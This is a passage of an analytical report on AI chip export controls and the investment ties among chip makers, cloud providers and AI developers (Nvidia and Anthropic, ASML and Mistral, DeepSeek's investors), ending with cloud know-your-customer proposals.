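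The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but generally exempts customers with American headquarters or an American parent. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can therefore expand in these countries more easily than their foreign competitors, though they still cannot freely rent the chips to large Chinese customers. The rule also formally removes most of the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration had already abandoned.

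Congress is close to going further. Its leaders plan to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for more than half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips, and the MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines.

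Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first supported the bills on 3 December (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal reports that his approval was the last the leaders needed to include them in the defense bill. Both houses still have to pass the final text, and the president has to sign it. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that he may have no choice but to bargain.

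### What a stake might change

A chip maker that owns part of an American developer gains something from controls that hold back the developer's Chinese rivals. If Chinese models get worse or more expensive, OpenAI and Anthropic can win customers and charge more, and Nvidia's shares in them rise in value. Nvidia should therefore oppose the controls less than it did before investing.

The opposite worry is that the investment weakens the developer's support for controls. A developer that hopes for more money or earlier deliveries from Nvidia may avoid calling for rules that would reduce Nvidia's sales. If so, we would expect Anthropic to have become quieter about China after November 2025.

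Export controls would gain a powerful supporter if Nvidia came to accept them, but would lose an influential one if Anthropic stopped defending them.

### Would Nvidia's shares make up for lost sales in China?

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that China could be worth about $50 billion a year to the company. Nvidia would not keep all the profit on licensed sales, because the government takes 25% of the revenue. At Nvidia's gross margin of 75%, the remaining profit before tax and other costs is

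sales × (0.75 − 0.25) = half of sales

The table shows how much Nvidia's shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, at a combined price of $40 billion, would have to rise in value to make up for a ban on licensed sales.

| Yearly licensed sales lost | Yearly profit lost | Rise needed to offset one year | Rise needed to offset five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5 billion | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| $20 billion | $10 billion | 25% | 125% |
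| $50 billion | $25 billion | 62.5% | 312.5% |

If Huang's estimate was right and a ban lasted five years, the ban alone would have to more than quadruple the two developers' value for Nvidia's stakes to make up for its lost profit. A 10% increase is easier to imagine, and would give Nvidia a one-time gain of $4 billion, as much as it would earn from $8 billion of licensed sales.

Nvidia's shares in other companies, including the Anthropic purchase, are worth about $120 billion. If all of them benefited from the ban, a 21% rise in their value would cover one year's loss of a $50 billion market. But they include shares in companies such as Intel and Corning, which gain little when a Chinese AI developer falls behind.

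The calculation assumes that Nvidia cannot sell the chips elsewhere, but during a shortage it often can. Suppose an accelerator sells for $40,000 and costs $10,000 to produce. A sale to China leaves Nvidia with $20,000 after the government takes its $10,000, while a sale to an American cloud company leaves $30,000. If American customers would buy every chip at the same price, a ban costs Nvidia nothing in the short run, and even a small gain on its shares in AI developers would be a reason to accept the ban.

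Huang objects to the controls mainly because of their long-run effects. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he warned in May 2025 that Nvidia's absence would not stop demand and that Huawei was already stepping in. Developers who have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips may not come back when Nvidia has chips to spare. This loss is hard to estimate, but Nvidia has acted as if it would be larger than anything the company could gain as a shareholder.

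Amazon and Google have a much stronger reason to favor export controls because their stakes in Anthropic are far larger. Neither depends on selling accelerators to China, but both could lose Chinese cloud customers under the new remote-access rule.

### Nvidia and Anthropic before the investment

In spring 2025 Anthropic supported the Biden administration's worldwide chip limits and asked for stricter enforcement against smuggling. It wrote that smugglers had hidden chips in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nolan reports that Nvidia dismissed these stories as "tall tales" and accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to win the AI race. Anthropic replied that national security mattered more than any one company's interest.

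Anthropic could also gain commercially from the policy, since controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Nvidia's accusation therefore had some basis, but Nvidia had a commercial interest too, because the controls reduced its sales.

The dispute became personal that summer. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, escalated his public argument with Huang in an emotional podcast interview on 30 July. Despite the dispute, Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic less than four months later. Nvidia had a commercial reason to do so, because Anthropic relied heavily on Google's and Amazon's chips and Nvidia wanted it to use more GPUs.

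### Nvidia and Anthropic after the investment

Amodei continued to criticize chip sales to China after the investment. On 20 January 2026, about two months after Nvidia's announcement, he told Bloomberg at the World Economic Forum in Davos that shipping H200s to China would be "a big mistake". *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him as saying, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea."

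Amodei was criticizing a decision that directly benefited his new investor. Storyboard18's *Anthropic CEO criticises Nvidia and US administration at Davos* (2026) presents his remarks as criticism of both the chip makers and the government, and notes Nvidia's plan to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In an essay that month, quoted by Quartz, Amodei wrote that "we should absolutely not be selling chips" to the Chinese Communist Party.

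The timing makes this better evidence than criticism from a developer that already has its investor's money. When Amodei spoke out in January, Nvidia had announced an upper limit for its investment in Anthropic and still had $10 billion, or close to it, left to pay. Anthropic later received the money.

Nvidia did not move towards Anthropic's position either. In an April interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Huang called Amodei's comparison "lunacy", according to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*. He argued that China already had enough computing power for major AI development and that treating it as an enemy was a mistake.

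On another occasion, Huang called the comparison with atomic bombs "stupid", arguing that a billion people have Nvidia GPUs and that he would recommend them to his own family. Tom's Hardware, which quotes this reply, also reports that he thinks the export controls have failed and backfired.

Huang's reply does not address Amodei's main concern, which is what a government could do with hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Ordinary people's safe use of GPUs for games is little evidence of that. His claim that China already has enough computing power is more relevant, but it conflicts with what DeepSeek's head said, which was that his company's problem was bans on advanced chips.

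### Nvidia's change of tone

Nvidia did become more accommodating in late 2026, when Congress was investigating whether its chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had not disclosed a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive who has suspected ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned to the post later that month. He says he did not believe the executive was a spy or that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

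On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. Anthropic had made the same general claim about smuggling 19 months earlier.

Jensen Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), lists three principles: the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, America should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest quantities, and open models matter for innovation. In it, he endorsed none of the bills, but wrote that the government sets policy and Nvidia must comply.

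Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for government audits. The requirement could help enforce export controls even if Congress never passed the tracking bill.

Nvidia's shares in AI developers probably did not cause the change. The company had agreed to invest in Anthropic a year earlier and in OpenAI nine months earlier, with no visible change at either time. The new tone came within weeks of the scandal. *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reports that lawmakers and campaigners told Reuters the affair made new chip laws more likely. A company facing that prospect has good reason to appear cooperative, whatever shares it owns.

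### What the other suppliers and OpenAI asked for

In 2025 the main fight in Congress was over the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chip makers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other countries of concern. The Senate included it in its defence bill in October, but negotiators left it out of the final version in December.

Nvidia lobbied to remove it, with support from the White House. Jim Banks, the senator behind the bill, said at the December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it, and that Huang now claimed to support it.

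The table compares the companies' known positions. A dash means that a company has no widely known position on the bill or bills.

| Company | Interest | GAIN AI Act, 2025 | Chip bills, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | sells accelerators | against | trade group against chip tracking; reportedly lobbied against the package |
| AMD | sells accelerators | — | trade group against chip tracking; reportedly lobbied against the package |
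| Microsoft | buys Nvidia chips, owns part of OpenAI | for, publicly | — |
| Amazon | buys Nvidia chips, owns part of Anthropic | for, privately | — |
| Google | relies mostly on its own chips, owns part of Anthropic | — | — |
| OpenAI | rents computing power | — | — |

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Amazon's cloud business had told Senate staff it supported the GAIN AI Act, which Microsoft already backed publicly. Both companies owned large stakes in American developers, but they also buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, and the act would have given them priority over Chinese customers.

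Google also owned a large part of Anthropic but took no public side on the act. It uses Nvidia's chips much less because it designs its own, so priority in buying them was worth less to it. The lobbying therefore fits the companies' interests as chip buyers better than their interests as shareholders, although three companies are too few to be sure.

The evidence for the chip makers' position in 2026 comes partly from a weaker source. Mills (2026) wrote in September, in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, that the two companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the China provisions of the defence bill. By then Nvidia had invested in OpenAI, and AMD had promised to invest in Anthropic. If Mills is right, neither company's stake was enough to make it accept tighter controls.

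The companies' public and private statements on chip tracking may have differed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who cosponsors the bill, gives a different account of his talks with Nvidia. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), he says Nvidia's representatives told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put that in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it. Foster has a political interest in making the bill look practical, but Nvidia's later decision to require tracking software supports his account.

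OpenAI's position is harder to classify. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he doubted that export controls on chips would work. Nvidia announced its original plan to invest in OpenAI a month later, so the deal cannot have caused his doubts, although the companies may already have been negotiating.

OpenAI also has an unusual interest in AMD's sales, because its warrant for AMD shares is worth more if AMD does well in China. Controls on AMD's exports could therefore help OpenAI against Chinese competitors but reduce the value of its warrant. OpenAI has not campaigned prominently for stricter controls, but Altman's earlier doubts about them would explain that even if OpenAI had no financial ties to Nvidia or AMD.

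### The government's financial interest

The US government, which decides on export licences, now also has a financial interest in chip sales. It receives 25% of the revenue from licensed H200 sales to China, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026) reported in January. Because the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports, the administration collects the money as an import tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

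If Nvidia sold $50 billion of licensed chips a year, the government would receive $12.5 billion, and it would lose that income by refusing the licences. Cloud companies face a similar conflict of interest when they enforce limits on computing power.

The budgetary incentive is weak, since even $12.5 billion is only about a quarter of 1% of federal revenue. The payment may matter more politically, because a president can present a controversial export as a good deal for taxpayers. The payment also makes it harder for officials to argue that they approve sales only on security grounds.

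The administration's decisions do not consistently match the government's financial interest. It allowed H200 sales on condition that it received a share, but it now receives nothing because Nvidia has stopped those sales. The remote-access rule also gives the government no direct revenue. It could push some Chinese companies to buy licensed chips instead of renting chips abroad, but this would bring in revenue only if Nvidia resumed sales.

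The government also owns part of Intel, an American chip designer and manufacturer. In August 2025 the government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares, about 10% of the company, for $8.9 billion, with grant money that Intel had won but not yet received. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. If Intel's share price rises by $10, the government's stake gains $4.3 billion, as much as it would collect from $17 billion in licensed chip sales.

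The government's stake in Intel gives it a reason to care about the company's business in China, which brought in 29% of Intel's revenue in 2024. Most of that revenue came from ordinary processors, so a ban on exporting advanced AI accelerators would hurt Intel less than Nvidia.

A more direct conflict could arise if officials offered easier export licences to chip designers that had Intel make their chips. Nvidia and the government both own shares in Intel, and Nvidia has agreed to develop products with it. There is no public evidence that Nvidia received a licence in return.

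At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren made the broader accusation that Huang and his friends in the administration "stand to make a lot of money from selling out" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). That would involve private profits, and the federal share and the Intel stake are not evidence of those.

Nvidia's political access is better documented. Mollman and Feldman report that Trump called Huang twice while Huang was absent as chief executive. Vice President JD Vance offered to make officials available to reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return. During the hearing, Trump wrote that the investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be allowed to continue his work if it found nothing important (PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026)).

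Some power over the controls may have moved within the government. BIS normally writes such rules, but it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the remote-access rule. The Senate committee has also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### How much can one case show?

The fear that Nvidia's investment would silence Anthropic has the least support. Anthropic kept criticising chip sales to China while the investment was pending, and Nvidia invested anyway. The idea that owning shares would make Nvidia accept export controls has only slightly more support, because Nvidia kept defending sales to China after it invested. That idea fits the cloud companies' behaviour better, but their interest as chip buyers explains the same behaviour.

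However, Anthropic is probably the developer least likely to give in. It was already publicly known for supporting export controls, and dropping that support soon after Nvidia's announcement would have been embarrassing. Nvidia's stake in Anthropic is small, and Anthropic can also use Google's and Amazon's chips. A developer that depended entirely on Nvidia might behave differently.

OpenAI, which also relies on Nvidia's guarantee for its Ohio data centres, would be a harder test of independence. But OpenAI did not strongly support chip controls beforehand, so its silence now cannot show that Nvidia influenced it. The most informative case would be a developer that had publicly supported the controls, depended on Nvidia's chips and then accepted a large investment from the company.

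Official lobbying records would not answer this question, because American companies must report each quarter how much they spend on lobbying and which bills they lobby on, but not whether they support or oppose those bills. Amazon's support for the GAIN AI Act became public only through a news report, and Nvidia's private view of chip tracking became public only because a congressman described it.

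## How do the ties work in Europe and China?

In Europe and China, governments invest in AI developers alongside the suppliers. ASML, Samsung and a fund set up by the European Commission own part of Mistral. Chip makers, cloud companies and state-owned firms have bought shares in DeepSeek. Both developers still want Nvidia's chips, which limits how much independence their new shareholders can give them.

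### ASML's investment in Mistral

ASML (2025) announced on 9 September 2025 that it would lead Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round. It provided €1.3 billion and received about 11% of the company, counting shares Mistral may still have to issue. The round valued Mistral at €11.7 billion and made ASML its main shareholder, according to École Polytechnique's *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025). Nvidia and the French public investment bank Bpifrance, both existing shareholders, also took part.

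ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, joined Mistral's Strategic Committee. ASML describes the role as advisory, though some reports, such as The Decoder's *ASML becomes the largest shareholder in Mistral AI*, called it a board seat. Dassen can comment on Mistral's strategy and technology, and he probably hears about its plans early, but he has no known power to block them.

ASML and Mistral also agreed to explore using Mistral's models in ASML's products, research and operations. ASML is therefore Mistral's customer, whereas Nvidia and Amazon sell to the developers they part-own. ASML's money can return to it only indirectly, if Mistral's demand for GPUs leads Nvidia to order more chips from TSMC and TSMC to buy more machines from ASML.

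Dassen explains the technical purpose of the collaboration in *Financial performance*, part of ASML's annual report for 2025. A temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can disturb a machine that works to nanometre accuracy, so a model that assesses such disturbances could improve the machine's performance. Mistral's language model also helps ASML's engineers write software. Dassen gives no figures for what the collaboration has achieved.

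The €1.3 billion investment was small for ASML, equal to 4% of its 2025 sales of €32.7 billion. Euronews' *ASML posts record sales* (2026) reports that quarterly sales had reached a record €11.7 billion by the third quarter of 2026 and that ASML could not keep up with demand from AI. At that rate, the investment equals about ten days of sales.

### Business or European sovereignty?

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told the Financial Times that the company did not "pick Mistral because they're European". He called any gain for European sovereignty an "additional benefit". Van Gerven (2025), in *The Mistral deal*, doubts that the business and sovereignty motives can be separated, because a technologically stronger Europe is good for ASML's business in the current political climate.

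Others emphasize political motives for ASML's stake in Mistral. Reuters' sources, cited by The Decoder, said the stake was meant to reduce Europe's dependence on American and Chinese models. IO+'s *Why ASML is investing $1.5B in Mistral and why it makes sense* calls the deal "industrial policy via the market". The investment bank Jefferies, quoted in the Dutch newspaper article *ASML CEO*, concludes that ASML's motives were mainly geopolitical, since thousands of large companies use AI in product development without buying shares in the developer.

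Jefferies makes a strong case that ASML didn't need the shares to get the software, but a weaker case against another business reason for investing. ASML would be building a supplier's models into machines it sells for decades, so it would want that supplier to survive and listen to it. In the same article, the consultant Wouter Huygen finds the investment understandable because ASML is known for taking internal technology development very far, though he also sees a clear link to sovereignty. ASML's political connections, such as its appointment of the former French finance minister Bruno Le Maire as an adviser, are consistent with either a business or a sovereignty motive.

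### The stake a year later

In September 2026 Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, including the new money. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* names Samsung as the lead investor and lists ASML and Nvidia among the existing shareholders that took part. It does not give the amount each invested.

If ASML had bought no new shares, the round would have reduced its stake to about

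11% × (21 − 3) ÷ 21 = 9.4%

ASML would have needed to invest roughly €330 million to keep its stake in Mistral at 11%. At the new price, its original Mistral shares are worth about €2.0 billion, a paper gain of around €0.7 billion. Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) correctly reports that Mistral's valuation nearly doubled, but part of that increase is the €3 billion raised, and the price of ASML's Mistral shares rose by only about half.

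Samsung would have had to provide about two thirds of the money in the funding round to own as much of Mistral as ASML does. Samsung also buys ASML's machines and owns shares in Anthropic, so its interests in AI extend beyond Europe.

The Scaleup Europe Fund co-led Mistral's €3 billion funding round. According to *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026), the European Commission set up this fund of roughly €5 billion so that large European technology companies would not have to raise money abroad. Yet a South Korean company led the round, and American investors joined it. The fund also gives the Commission a conflict of interest, because it enforces the EU's rules for large AI models, including Mistral's. The investment firm EQT manages the fund, which partly separates the Commission's two roles.

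It's still unclear whether Mistral can compete, even with the new money. Analysts cited in Gulf Times' *Mistral emerges as last best hope for Europe AI contender* had asked whether ASML's investment was too small and came too late. Mistral calls its €3 billion round the largest share sale ever by a European technology company, but Anthropic raised more than ten times as much in May 2026.

### Does the stake affect the lithography chokepoint?

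ASML sells machines to chip factories, so it cannot give Mistral priority for chips. An EUV machine at TSMC prints chips for Nvidia, Google and AMD. If ASML withheld machines, every developer would get fewer accelerators, including Mistral, whose data centres run on Nvidia's GPUs.

ASML needs a Dutch licence to export its most advanced machines, and the Netherlands has never let it ship an EUV machine to China. SMIC, China's largest foundry, had ordered one, but the Dutch government let the export licence lapse in 2019 under American pressure. In September 2023 the Netherlands began to require licences for the better machines of the previous generation, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. A year later it added two older models whose export the United States had been controlling itself.

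The EU has a common list of goods that need an export licence, but national governments grant or refuse the licences. The Netherlands introduced its export rules for deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines as a national measure, which EU law allows on security grounds. The European Commission therefore has little direct say over exports of these chipmaking machines.

The United States has more power over sales of ASML's machines, because the machines contain American parts, including light sources built in San Diego, and US export rules can reach foreign products with such parts. The MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress, would press allies to match American limits on chipmaking machines. None of these powers depends on who owns Mistral.

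The stake could still change what ASML wants from the controls, since Mistral competes with Chinese developers. But if tighter controls raised Mistral's value by 10%, ASML would gain about €0.2 billion once. At its 2025 gross margin of 52.8%, it would lose as much by giving up

0.2 ÷ 0.528 = €0.38 billion

of sales, or two to three EUV machines at the roughly $180 million each that The Decoder reports. ASML's DUV sales to China were stronger than it expected in 2025, so it has far more to lose there than it could gain through Mistral.

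### Other ways the stake could matter

ASML's stake in Mistral could affect compute governance indirectly, through politics or through the two companies' shared dependence on the United States.

| Route | Documented | Not documented |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying on EU AI rules | both chief executives have signed joint appeals | that the stake changed ASML's position |
| European data centres | Mistral will spend part of its new money on computing capacity | that ASML influences where or how Mistral builds |
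| Exposure to US policy | ASML needs American parts and Mistral uses American chips | that Washington has pressed one company through the other |

The evidence is strongest for lobbying. In *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet co-signed opinion piece with European technology companies*, Fouquet, Faury and colleagues, the heads of ASML, Mistral, Airbus, Ericsson, Nokia, SAP and Siemens, urge European leaders to support industrial AI and build up whole technology ecosystems. But ASML and Mistral were already allies in July 2025, two months before the investment, when both signed an open letter from European companies asking the Commission to pause parts of the AI Act for two years. ASML uses AI and sells to chip makers, so it had its own reasons to want lighter rules. Its stake in Mistral also gives it a financial interest in the rules for model developers, but the stake's effect would be hard to separate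 from those reasons.

The data-centre route is weaker because ASML earns so little from any single site. A data centre full of Nvidia GPUs would also give Europe little independence, although local ownership would protect Europe if a foreign cloud company withdrew its service.

If Washington restricted chip sales to Europe, European governments could threaten to restrict ASML's exports in return. Carrying out that threat would hurt ASML, reduce the supply of chips to Mistral and could prompt the United States to withhold parts from ASML. ASML's shares in Mistral would add slightly to the damage, since ASML would lose money on them as well.

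### Who owns China's AI developers?

China's cloud companies bought shares in AI developers before ASML did. Alibaba, the largest of them, disclosed in its annual report for the year to March 2024 that it had invested about $800 million for a stake of roughly 36% in Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Later funding rounds will have reduced that percentage. The Financial Times reported that some of Alibaba's investment in start-ups came as credit for its own cloud services, which is the simplest form of circular financing.

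Tencent also bought shares in Moonshot in 2024. Alibaba and Tencent both invested in Zhipu and MiniMax, which have since gone public in Hong Kong. They develop their own models too, so they have the same conflict of interest as Google and Amazon.

DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026. It then raised about 51 billion yuan, or more than $7 billion, including about 20 billion yuan from its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who kept control (Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). By the end of October it had raised another 105.5 billion yuan, about $16 billion, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan.

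The table shows investors that supply computing power or what it is made with, along with the state's AI fund.

| Investor | Role | Investment in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC | foundry, state-owned | second round, amount unpublished |
| CXMT and its chairman | memory | second round, amount unpublished |
| GigaDevice | chip design, mainly memory | second round, amount unpublished |
| Tencent | cloud services and its own models | 10 billion yuan in each round |
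| China Mobile | telecoms and cloud, state-owned | about 8 billion yuan in the second round |
| China Telecom | telecoms and cloud, state-owned | 2 to 8 billion yuan in the second round |
| National AI fund | state investment fund | about 1 billion yuan in each round |

The evidence for SMIC and CXMT is thinner than for the others. It comes from details of the round that The Information obtained and reported in *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, which the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 summarised in *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, which draws on company registration records, names GigaDevice but not SMIC or CXMT. They may have invested through funds or subsidiaries. CXMT's chairman, Zhu Yiming, also founded GigaDevice, so the reports could partly describe the same money.

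Neither account lists Huawei, the main Chinese designer of AI accelerators, as an investor. The chip companies that invested in DeepSeek manufacture chips or make memory. No Chinese supplier is known to have a role in DeepSeek like Nvidia's in OpenAI.

State semiconductor money reaches DeepSeek indirectly, through the national AI fund. That fund got nearly all of its 60 billion yuan from the third phase of the state chip fund, known as the Big Fund. The Big Fund also finances Chinese chip factories, whose chips DeepSeek could use.

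### Shares without votes, again

DeepSeek's investors have about as little formal power as Amazon and Google have at Anthropic. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) explains that the 31 investors in the second round put their money into a partnership, which owns 17.265% of DeepSeek's main company. They have no votes in DeepSeek. Liang's firm kept only 0.0001% of the partnership, but Chinese law lets it run the partnership as general partner, whatever the size of its stake.

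Tencent's affiliates provided about 9.6% of the money in that partnership, which gives them

9.6% × 17.265% = 1.7%

of DeepSeek, plus whatever they received for the first 10 billion yuan. First-round investors also agreed not to sell for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner, so they are more committed than the suppliers in Anthropic's placement, who accepted no such restriction.

In DeepSeek's first funding round, the national AI fund was the only outside investor that did not have to give up its vote, although it provided just 2% of the money. In the second round, state-owned investors supplied about 27% of the money, or 28 billion yuan. Most of them can't vote on DeepSeek's affairs either. But the Chinese state can influence developers without owning shares, by regulating their models, directing state-owned cloud companies and deciding which foreign chips may enter the country.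 The state's growing investment is a better sign of how important it considers DeepSeek than of how much control it has gained.

DeepSeek is preparing to go public in Shanghai, according to 郑. A prospectus could show how much SMIC and CXMT invested and whether they also have supply agreements with DeepSeek.

### How export controls change the choice of chips and investors

Export controls make foreign chips expensive and their supply uncertain. During the four months of DeepSeek's second funding round, the price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, according to 智东西. That was more than five times the price in most countries. Two people familiar with the matter said DeepSeek doubled the size of the round partly because of the rising price. The company also wanted reserves in case the AI boom ended.

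If DeepSeek spent the entire 105.5 billion yuan on such servers, it could buy

105.5 billion ÷ 19 million × 8 ≈ 44,000 GPUs

At a fifth of the price, the same money would buy about 222,000 chips, roughly as many as SpaceX's Colossus 1 holds. The difference gives Chinese developers a strong reason to adapt their software to Huawei's chips, even if each chip is slower.

The Chinese government also pushes developers towards domestic chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. A developer that wants to rent capacity from a state-owned cloud company must therefore make its models work on Chinese hardware, whatever the US government decides.

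Investment rules also narrow the choice of shareholders. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have barred Americans from many investments in Chinese companies that make advanced chips or train very large models. The rules exclude many foreign investors, but they don't fully explain who bought into DeepSeek. Yicai Global describes overwhelming demand for the round, so Liang could probably have filled it without state investors. He may have wanted shareholders who could help with chips, electricity or permits.

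### Do these blocs weaken foreign chokepoints?

Domestic shareholders reduce one kind of foreign influence. Because DeepSeek has no American investors, Washington cannot threaten it with losing them. For control over computing power, though, the supply of chips and chipmaking machines matters more than the source of the money. Owning shares in DeepSeek does not give SMIC access to EUV lithography machines.

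The price of Nvidia servers in China suggests that the chip controls still limit supply. Buyers would be unlikely to pay five times the usual price if Huawei could supply enough equally useful chips. Part of the premium may reflect the cost of rewriting software for Huawei's chips, which would fall as more developers switched. The worldwide memory shortage also raised prices, but it affects other countries too, so it cannot explain the fivefold gap.

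Akimitsu argues that a chokepoint usually threatens the supply of an input more than its price, because the input makes up a small part of the final product's cost. This fits lithography. SMIC could afford EUV machines, but no one is allowed to sell it any, so it has to print fine patterns in several passes with DUV machines. Accelerators are different because they make up a large part of a developer's costs. Chinese developers can still get some through unofficial channels or rent them abroad, so the controls work partly like a very high tax.

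SMIC's and CXMT's investments do little to change this in the short run. Their money goes to DeepSeek, and returns to Chinese factories only if DeepSeek orders domestic chips. Such orders would help the factories improve and would justify new production lines. Shareholders in the same developer may also find it easier to agree on a common design for chips, memory and models. Large orders and working training runs would therefore be better evidence than a list of investors that a Chinese supply chain could replace Nvidia's.

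China also has chokepoints. It dominates gallium production and rare-earth processing, which supply materials that chip and equipment makers need. Akimitsu scores gallium production at almost 9,800 and rare-earth processing at 8,100 on the concentration index, where a monopoly scores 10,000. China restricted exports of gallium in 2023 and of several rare earths in 2025, so the United States and the Netherlands have to expect retaliation when they tighten controls on machines or chips. The threat of retaliation protects Chinese developers more than any supplier's shareholding does.

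For now, a rule enforced through Nvidia, TSMC and the American cloud companies would cover most of the world's AI computing power. Chinese companies owned about 5% of it at the end of 2025, and some of that was Nvidia hardware. The rule would cover a smaller share as Huawei's output grew, and Western governments would need China's agreement to cover the rest. European ownership of Mistral doesn't create a similar gap, because Mistral's computing power comes from the same chip makers as OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

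## Can a supplier be relied on to monitor or cut off a developer it part-owns?

A government can probably rely on suppliers to carry out an order that officials can check. Suppliers are less dependable when they have to notice and report a danger on their own, because one with a large stake in the developer may lose more from a fall in the value of that stake than from lost sales. Yet in June 2026 Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, told US officials about a weakness in an Anthropic model, and the next day the government issued an order that made Anthropic withdraw the model.

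### What cloud providers would have to do

Banks have to establish who their customers are, a duty called "know your customer". Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power. It would work in five steps:

1. The government sets a threshold in total operations and revises it as training becomes more efficient.
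2. The provider verifies the identity of any customer that wants to use more than this.
3. It keeps records of what the customer uses and looks for fraud.
4. It reports customers that match a high-risk profile written by the government.
5. It denies access to customers the government has named as a concern.

A provider can estimate the operations from its bills:

operations = chips × seconds × operations per second × share of capacity in use

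An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A training run using 100,000 H100s at 40% of that rate would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. A developer that uses several providers, as Anthropic does, could stay below the threshold at each one by dividing its work among them, so Egan and Heim want providers to cooperate.

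Egan and Heim see an advantage in oversight through cloud providers over controls on chip sales, because a provider can end a customer's access at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives cloud providers four roles: protecting models from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and restricting those that break the rules. It compares providers to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and stop some from boarding.

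A provider can probably tell from billing and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one. But without access to the customer's code and data, it cannot tell what data the model learns from or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Techniques that would let a customer prove such facts without revealing its secrets need more research.

The rules Heim and colleagues propose also cover providers owned by a developer or closely linked to one. Otherwise, a developer could escape the rules by describing its computing as internal. This matters for Google, which trains Gemini in its own data centres and bills no outside customer for that computing.

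Few of these duties are law in the United States. Biden's order directed the government to make cloud providers identify foreign customers and report those that trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department published a draft rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

| Supplier's duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Identify foreign cloud customers and report their large training runs | draft rule from 2024; Trump revoked the 2023 order |
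| Identify American developers and report their large training runs | proposal |
| Obtain a licence for chips going to data centres that give Chinese companies significant computing power | law since 19 November 2026 |
| Track the location or inventory of exported chips | bill before Congress |
| Run tracking software in specialist clouds outside the United States | Nvidia's own requirement |
| Verify a developer's safety tests, or cut off a developer that fails them | proposal |

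The November licensing rule comes closest to requiring customer identification. It applies when an exporter knows who will use the chips, and US export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. A company can't avoid the rule by deliberately staying ignorant, so chip sellers have good reason to ask data centres about their tenants. But the rule concerns Chinese users and gives officials no information about what OpenAI or Anthropic is training.

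### What a chip can report

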